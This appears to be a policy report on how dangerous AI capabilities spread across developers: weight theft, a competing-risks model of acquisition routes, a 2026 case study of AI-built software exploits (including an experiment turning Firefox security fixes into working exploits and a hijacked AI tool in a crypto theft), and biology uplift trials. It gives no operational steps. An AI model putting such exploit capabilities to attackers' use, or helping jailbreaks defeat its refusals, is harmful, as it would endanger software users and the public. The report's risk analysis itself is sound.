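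Few thefts have become public. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets, though not a finished model, and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. The best-known loss of model weights was a leak in March 2023, when somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers. Public cases are a poor guide to how often theft succeeds, because a competent spy may leave no trace and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it.

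The leading developers don't claim to be secure against every attacker. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protection as models become more capable. The standard it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. Yusuf Mahmood emphasised those attackers in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. He expects Chinese methods of acquiring American AI to escalate and, in the extreme case, to involve substantial support from China's national security agencies.

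### Holding weights and using them

Anyone with enough disk space can store Kimi K3's weights, but few can run the model. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 connected AI chips. Even when compressed, the weights would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The remaining memory holds the text the model is processing, up to a million tokens, and the additional chips let it answer faster and serve more users at once.

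Chips of the kind used to train Grok 4 rent for around $2 an hour each, and newer chips cost more. At $2 an hour, 64 chips would cost about $3,100 a day, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for a company or a successful criminal gang, especially for a few days at a time.

Smaller models need much less memory. The larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek published six small distilled versions of R1 along with the full model.

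Renting solves the hardware problem for most users. Those who don't want a hosting company to see their requests can rent the chips and load the weights themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying but may not know what the model is doing. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. They point out that Amazon's cloud service cut off the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These measures work less well for a published model, because a customer rejected by one company can try another, possibly in a different country.

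Even when everyone has the same weights, the actors with the most compute can run the most copies of the model. Anthropic's nearly $10 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter would, at the same rental price, pay for about 35,000 groups of 64 chips running continuously. Anthropic needs much of that money for training and for its customers, but it could still run far more copies than a gang with one such group. Pilz and colleagues think that leading developers could use this advantage for defence even after their models are no longer the best. For example, they could use more copies to search more software for flaws, though the software's owners would still have to install the fixes.

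### How the routes combine

An actor that can use several routes gets the capability from whichever one delivers first. Commey models this with a formula from the theory of competing risks. Suppose that route j delivers at a constant rate λ_j, which means that in any short period of length dt it has a probability of λ_j × dt of succeeding. If the routes are independent, the rate of the first arrival is the sum of all the rates:

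Λ = Σ λ_j

The average wait is 1/Λ, and the probability that route j delivers first is λ_j/Λ.

In an invented example, a follower could get the capability by retraining it at a rate of 0.5 a year (an average wait of two years on its own), through an open release at 2 a year (six months), or by theft at 0.2 a year (five years). With all three routes open, the rates add up to 2.7 a year, so the average wait is 4.4 months. The next table shows what happens when one route closes.

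| Available routes | Total rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7 | 4.4 months |
| No theft | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| No retraining | 2.2 | 5.5 months |
| No open release | 0.7 | 17.1 months |

Smaller actors first get a capability through whichever route is fastest, which is an open release 74% of the time. Perfect security against theft would add less than two weeks to their average wait, while ending open releases would add more than a year.

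The rates also depend on the actor. A gang with no training budget and no skilled spies has a rate close to zero for retraining and theft, so it waits for an open release or tries to misuse a hosted model. An intelligence service may have a much higher rate for theft than the 0.2 in the example. Commey assumes total rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These figures are also illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates, and a lag between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular actor needs to get a capability.

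A constant rate describes some routes poorly. It implies that a follower who has been training for a year is no closer to success than one who started yesterday. This makes little difference in the example, since retraining is slow anyway. If retraining always took exactly two years, the average wait would rise only from 4.4 to 5.4 months.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and Commey acknowledges that the model rules out shocks that affect several routes at once. Chip controls could be such a shock, because the companies that publish open-weight models need chips too. Halving only the rate of retraining would raise the average wait to 4.9 months, but halving the rate of open releases as well would raise it to 8.3 months. Similarly, better defences against distillation could delay the next open release if the company that publishes it relies on copying. Adding up the rates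 as if the routes were independent can therefore underestimate the effect of a single measure.

Finally, an actor has a capability only once it can use it. Commey treats the setup time after a release as a separate delay. If a model's weights are released in month four and a hospital needs three months to find a server and someone to run it, the hospital has the capability in month seven, unless it gets a substitute elsewhere first.

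### Who decides whether a capability spreads

Most small actors can get a dangerous capability once a single developer publishes a model that has it, even if every other developer holds back. If five developers can train such a model and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the probability that at least one does is 67%.

That developer has to be well funded, but it can be much poorer than the leaders. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and its annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million, according to Gordon (2026) in *Fortune*. That $2 billion is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and people who could never have raised even $2 million could download it.

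Such a company has commercial reasons to publish. Commey notes that an open model can attract developers, become a technical standard and undercut a competitor's product, while the harm from any misuse falls on other people. But a company's interests can change. If Moonshot comes to earn most of its money from its hosted service, giving away its best model will cost it more.

Governments only partly control whether a company publishes a model. As Commey points out, American chip controls may slow the training of future models, but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Chinese rules for AI services apply to companies that serve the public in China, and give the government no way to recall copies abroad. Both governments also encourage open models, the United States in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and China in its plan for global AI governance the same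 year.

US government threats have not stopped the publication of Chinese open models so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reports that in July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine these models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions within weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the Chinese models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and those of K3.1 Pro in November, two months after the US agencies named the company in their advisory.

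## Cyber exploitation in 2026: from one restricted model to a free download

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it, for example to read files or take over the machine. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills. Many flaws only crash a program, and modern software has several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine a few flaws before any of them is useful. This used to take a lot of time and expertise. In April 2026 an AI model could find vulnerabilities, combine them and build working exploits without human help, and its developer let only selected organisations use it. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good.

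### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.) It also chained several flaws into a single attack and built an exploit that lets an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine.

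Anthropic found the capability in its own tests and warned the public before it released the model widely, which is the best order for defenders. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that they were concerned less by the model's skill at finding complex flaws than by its ability to exploit them. The model could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, a building block such as the power to overwrite a piece of memory, and then join primitives into a complete attack. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited the first release to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

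The UK's AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint saved before the model was finished and the stronger version that the Glasswing partners received. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the stronger version completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security. AISI had not yet built test ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

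OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and was close behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for both models, measured with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. On a set of hard security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, the test that uses real flaws from Chrome, Mythos Preview clearly did better, scoring 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

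### Whether it was a jump

Some security specialists didn't believe Anthropic. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement a marketing stunt. The dispute was mainly about whether older models could already do most of what Mythos Preview did, in which case restricting the new model would protect nobody.

In June, Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch also explained why people had disagreed so sharply. Some early comparisons used the unfinished checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several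 of the older benchmarks had also become so easy that two models of quite different ability could both score close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a surge of spending on any good model might have produced a similar spike. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this is only partial evidence that small models could have found them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. curl's lead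 maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project had used before.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter. Both follow from its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. The Decoder reports that XBOW, a company that sells simulated attacks, had ten experts test the model and called it "a major advance", though XBOW also saw limits.

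So there is a good case for a jump in exploit building but not for a jump in finding flaws. Even the first case needs some qualification, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already brought a marked improvement in February, as *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fits the older trend after allowing for the time elapsed and the model's larger size. In his view, the change was that developers could increase size again. If he is right, Mythos Preview supports the idea that dangerous capabilities come from large training runs. The order among the leaders fits that idea less well, since Anthropic may well not have been the biggest spender of the five companies at the frontier, and OpenAI was only slightly behind it on most tests.

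### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained these skills by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

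The model has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. When compressed, it fits easily on four 80-gigabyte chips, which together rent for a little under $200 a day.

Open-weight models got better at building exploits very quickly over the summer. The table shows the share of ExploitBench's milestones that each model reached, with 16 milestones for each flaw.

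| Model | Weights public? | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | yes, June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | yes, July | 32.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | yes, August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | no | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's figures come from a news story by Baptista and Chen. The testers probably used different settings, in which case the table understates how far GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos Preview. The table puts those two models within three points of each other, but it also shows a 21-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which is hard to reconcile with the modest improvement that Anthropic reported.

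Anthropic published a direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. Chance alone would often produce a gap this large, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the danger of Chinese models, but it also had a reason not to find that a free model matched its most restricted one.

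Government testers broadly agreed with Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). That fits the rise from 21% to 54% in the table.

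GLM-5.3 did less well on longer tasks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models. In Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 finished 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 therefore completed 25 more tasks in the extra four hours, compared with 66 more for Mythos 5.

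The same skill helps defenders. Z.ai ran the model on real software and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. But the model's safeguards against misuse were weak, so attackers could use it almost as freely as defenders.

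### The Firefox experiment

Benchmarks use old flaws and simplified targets, so Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that people were using at the time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the result. The test focused on the patch gap, the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can learn from a fix where the flaw is before most users are protected.

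The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model succeeded if a user could have files stolen from their computer just by visiting a web page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Once everything was in place, each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. That is at least about $17,000 per version, which is still cheap for a serious criminal group.

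The six successes also overlap, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw in addition to the one revealed by the fix. The researchers told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October. A seventh attempt would therefore have been harder, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the failure is one of the clearer signs that GLM-5.3 had only some of the capabilities Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview had exploited every major browser, while GLM-5.3 could reliably exploit only one, with a published fix to guide it.

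### Disclosures and attacks

October had so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that it became known as "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform where companies keep their code. Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about open models, describes the surge in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyber incidents were under strain.

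A surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are working faster, not that attacks are increasing, since people who disclose a flaw usually want it repaired. It is also hard to tell how much open-weight models contributed. GLM-5.3 had been public for several weeks, which fits the timing, but Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities had already more than tripled in May, before any open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview.

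Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Later that month hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the thieves needed no AI for the rest. The theft is therefore poor evidence of how open-weight models help attackers.

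The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence too. Anthropic has been able to publish detailed accounts of criminals and spies using Claude because they sent their requests through its service. A gang with its own copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no such record, and investigators who find the damage may have no way to tell which model helped, if any did. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* had made privacy central to its argument before GLM-5.3 existed. On this view, most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task such as exploit building, and would gain more from a moderately skilled private assistant that helps with many tasks, including breaking into a victim's network and spreading through it. If so, the capability that matters most to ordinary criminals had already spread by June, and researchers who wait for spectacular new exploits are watching for the wrong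 thing.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of capability and had been free to download for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He expected such a leak to cause more incidents, but to accelerate existing trends rather than suddenly change the risk. He wrote that people who warned of disaster had in effect made a testable prediction, and that the evidence was going against them.

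The warnings he answers varied in strength. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have a supply of zero-days for almost all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the more reasonable kind. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin has since written that he is "50/50" on the question.

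Lambert's view has considerable merit, because an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, he points out, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious page, get people to visit it, and profit from the files. Each of these steps takes work and carries some risk of getting caught. A free exploit builder removes one obstacle but leaves these in place.

The trouble is the comparison between April and September. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had spent months searching critical software with Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A leak in April would have given attackers the same tool on the same day as defenders, with those flaws still open. What happened after August tells us how a partly prepared world copes with a slightly weaker model. It can't tell us much about an unprepared one. (One could reply that plenty of hospitals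 and small firms had done nothing to prepare by September either, and no publicly known wave of attacks hit them. That is a fair point, though many of them use software that the partners had repaired.)

Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October, after the surge in disclosures. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and isn't a cyber expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

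The record up to then counts against the strongest warnings, since a downloadable model close to Mythos Preview did not quickly cripple public infrastructure. It is less clear whether the April restriction was unnecessary or worked, because September would have been quiet in either case.

### What the leaders had by then

By most estimates, GLM-5.3 was about five to seven months behind the leading models when it was released. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June. OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that on a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. GPT-6 Astra, which came later,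 could break into Zero Energy, the simulated network that Mythos 5 had failed to breach.

These are improvements in the same skill, but in November and December the leading developers also announced that their models were finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks of starting, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, or recovering two large prime numbers from their product, which is about 309 digits long in this case. One weakness lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys in bulk. Security experts have long recommended longer keys, so the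 results mostly affect old systems that nobody has updated.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less about what they found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses that, they say, pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

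The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so its request doesn't show whether it was mainly worried about attackers or wanted to keep an advantage. The request does suggest that the agency took the findings seriously, and outsiders have little other evidence.

### How well the case fits

Exploit building roughly followed the invented example of capabilities X and Y, in which the leader has the more dangerous Y by the time the second actor gets X. Two large developers could build exploits in April. A secondary actor had most of that capability in August, when the leaders had better hacking models. University laboratories and small groups got it when Z.ai published its model's weights, as the account of open release predicts. None of them seems to have trained a comparable model from scratch.

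The fit is worse if Y has to be a distinct capability. Mythos 5 is a weak candidate because it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Breaking into Zero Energy is a stronger one, but GPT-6 Astra became available only after GLM-5.3. The cryptographic findings came to light two to three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The developers may have had these abilities before they announced them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that. The order is easier to defend if spread requires an open-weight model that fully matches the Mythos models in hard tests, which happened in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's trend line also points to November. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the leading closed models would otherwise have reached its level around November, about when an open-weight model did.

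Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find and exploit flaws, and the model did worse than its Western competitors on some other security and coding tests. A follower that knows which capability to aim for can concentrate its smaller budget there. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, it warned defenders but also showed other developers that the capability was achievable.

Stronger hacking models are plainly more dangerous than GLM-5.3, since they can do what it does and can also attack better-defended targets. The danger from models that can find weaknesses in cryptography is harder to judge. Mozilla can repair a flaw in Firefox within weeks, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. But a serious weakness in a widely used cryptographic method would affect every product that relies on it, and replacing such a method takes years. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1,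 a standard component of digital signatures, was weaker than it should be, but the main web browsers didn't stop accepting it for websites until 2017. Repairs also can't protect messages that have already been recorded, so an intelligence agency that stored encrypted messages a decade ago could read them as soon as it learned how to break the encryption.

The worst case is therefore much worse than anything a browser exploit could do, but the findings known so far are far less serious. They concern outdated keys or, according to the companies that found them, pose no immediate threat. GLM-5.3, by contrast, could attack the current version of a browser with 200 million users. As of December 2026, the capability that has spread is probably the greater practical danger.

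That could change faster than the lag between models suggests. Mythos Preview's skill at exploits spreads only as fast as comparable models do, but a cryptographic attack is an idea that may fit in a few pages. Once somebody publishes or leaks the attack, restricting the model can't contain it. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can then apply it without a good model, though some attacks would still need a lot of computing power.

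Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a weakness is kept secret and another developer's models find it a few months later, everyone still relying on the broken method will have lost months they could have used to replace it.

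## Biological weapons assistance: two orders of discovery

Someone still has to carry out a model's biological advice in a laboratory, whereas a software exploit is complete once the model has written it. This makes it harder to tell when a model has become dangerous in biology and who could misuse it first.

The order of discovery also depends on the type of model. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT can explain laboratory methods to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. The largest developers were the first to worry about this capability in their own models, and open-weight models followed, as they did with exploit building. Specialised biological models, which predict or design proteins and genomes, cost far less to train, and universities and nonprofit institutes have sometimes led the largest AI companies in building them. These models mainly help people who already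 know enough biology to use the results.

### When the leading developers could no longer rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections it had written for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that, based on the model's test results, it could no longer confidently rule out such help to people with a basic education in science or engineering. In one test, people who planned with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet, according to the model's system card (the safety report published with a model).

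Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later.

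These dates show when the developers' doubts became serious enough to act on. The models may have gained the capability earlier, later or not at all. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet OpenAI rated o3 below its High level.

Tests of 2026 models are still ambiguous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference is large, but the graders didn't consider even the best plans fully viable. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, below an expert baseline of 54%, so a model can apparently beat most virologists on one test and still score below ordinary experts on another.

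### Open-weight models on biology tests

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which had come out almost four months earlier, and was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had some reason to prefer this result, but few other developers have tested their own models this way.

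Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with twelve others, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the larger gpt-oss. The table shows four of the report's tests. Most of the expert references come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
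| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions) | virology methods | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Experts score this low partly because three of the tests give no partial credit. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others.

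All thirteen models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, meaning they did better than a typical specialist, and the lowest scored 48.3%. One of them, gpt-oss, was available for anyone to download three months after Anthropic's declaration. That makes the test a poor warning sign. Either the danger had spread by August 2025, or a high score is weak evidence that a model could help someone do harm. The laboratory trials suggest that the second explanation is closer to the truth.

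Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. Every release can meet this standard while the general level of capability rises, if each new model is only slightly better than the last one published.

The US government's CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct. According to CAISI, the model answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) often made its answers less detailed.

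None of this evidence shows how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. Reflection AI tested no closed models, CAISI didn't measure accuracy, and nobody seems to have repeated the leading developers' trials with open-weight models. The lag in general ability is a rough substitute. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index eight months after GPT-5 came out. The gap may be smaller on science questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. But GPQA Diamond is a poor way to compare models that all score above 90%.

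### Specialised biological models

Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, took about a thousandth as many operations as training GPT-3, and would cost about $100 at the price per operation estimated for Grok 4. The whole project cost far more because the company also had to pay its researchers and run many experiments.

So little compute can be enough when the task is narrow and the data are good. Biologists have spent decades collecting protein structures and genome sequences in public databases, and a model trained on them doesn't also have to handle law or programming. People who understand both biology and machine learning are scarcer than chips for this work, and many of them are at universities. (AlphaFold itself came from one of the richest AI companies, so cheap training only makes it possible for a small laboratory to be first.)

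Some specialised models have grown much larger since then. In 2025 the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model of DNA with 40 billion parameters, which they trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about seven times GPT-3's total but only a thirtieth of GPT-5's, and it would cost about $2 million at Grok 4's price per operation. A well-funded institute can afford such a run, and a laboratory with much less money can adapt the published model.

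In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that they had used genome models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Science* published the work in 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) says the study raises new questions about biosecurity. None of the largest AI companies seems to have reported anything similar with a general-purpose model before then.

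The novelty of the designs is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the method to training a language model further on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the first line of the *Rime* and asking for a long poem. On this view, the model had mostly absorbed one family of viruses and produced variations on it. This is a good reason not to treat the study as proof that AI can invent viruses, but eukaryote still wants researchers to stop this line of work before AI gains that ability.

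Few biological AI tools have safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, which weakens the model in the most worrying area. But users can train an open-weight model further, so the protection isn't permanent. Refusals, the usual safeguard in a chatbot, are also hard to build into a model that takes in sequences instead of written requests, because a sequence doesn't show what the user wants it for.

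General-purpose models have begun to catch up with specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-6 models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests of GPT-6.2's designs, at least one design for each of the five intended targets showed evidence of binding. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. In 2023, RFdiffusion, a specialised model from the University of Washington, succeeded with about 19% of its designs for five other targets. The two rates can't be compared directly because the targets differ too much, but by this measure OpenAI, one of the largest investors in compute, was about three years behind a university.

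Specialised models also supplied some of the sequences and helped OpenAI's models choose the candidates. Combining general-purpose and specialised models may matter more for misuse than either type alone, because a general-purpose model that can operate specialised tools lets people with less training use them. Many of the specialised tools are already public, so how soon somebody can combine the two depends mostly on when they get a good enough general-purpose model, and the largest developers have those first.

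### What happens when novices try

Researchers have tested how much AI helps beginners write plans and do laboratory work. The newest large trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), covered only plans. It recruited 527 people with little training to write attack plans in four weapons categories, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. The biology part had 139 participants. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

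The model's help counted as material only if it improved some score by at least a tenth of the scale and by more than chance would explain. It had to do so both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan they had already written. The help met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biology, and Amazon added protections before release. The specialists judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, but their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was only 2.6%.

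The standard is strict, so the model could have given some real help without meeting it. Amazon is also not among the five companies with the most compute, and a stronger model might have done better.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

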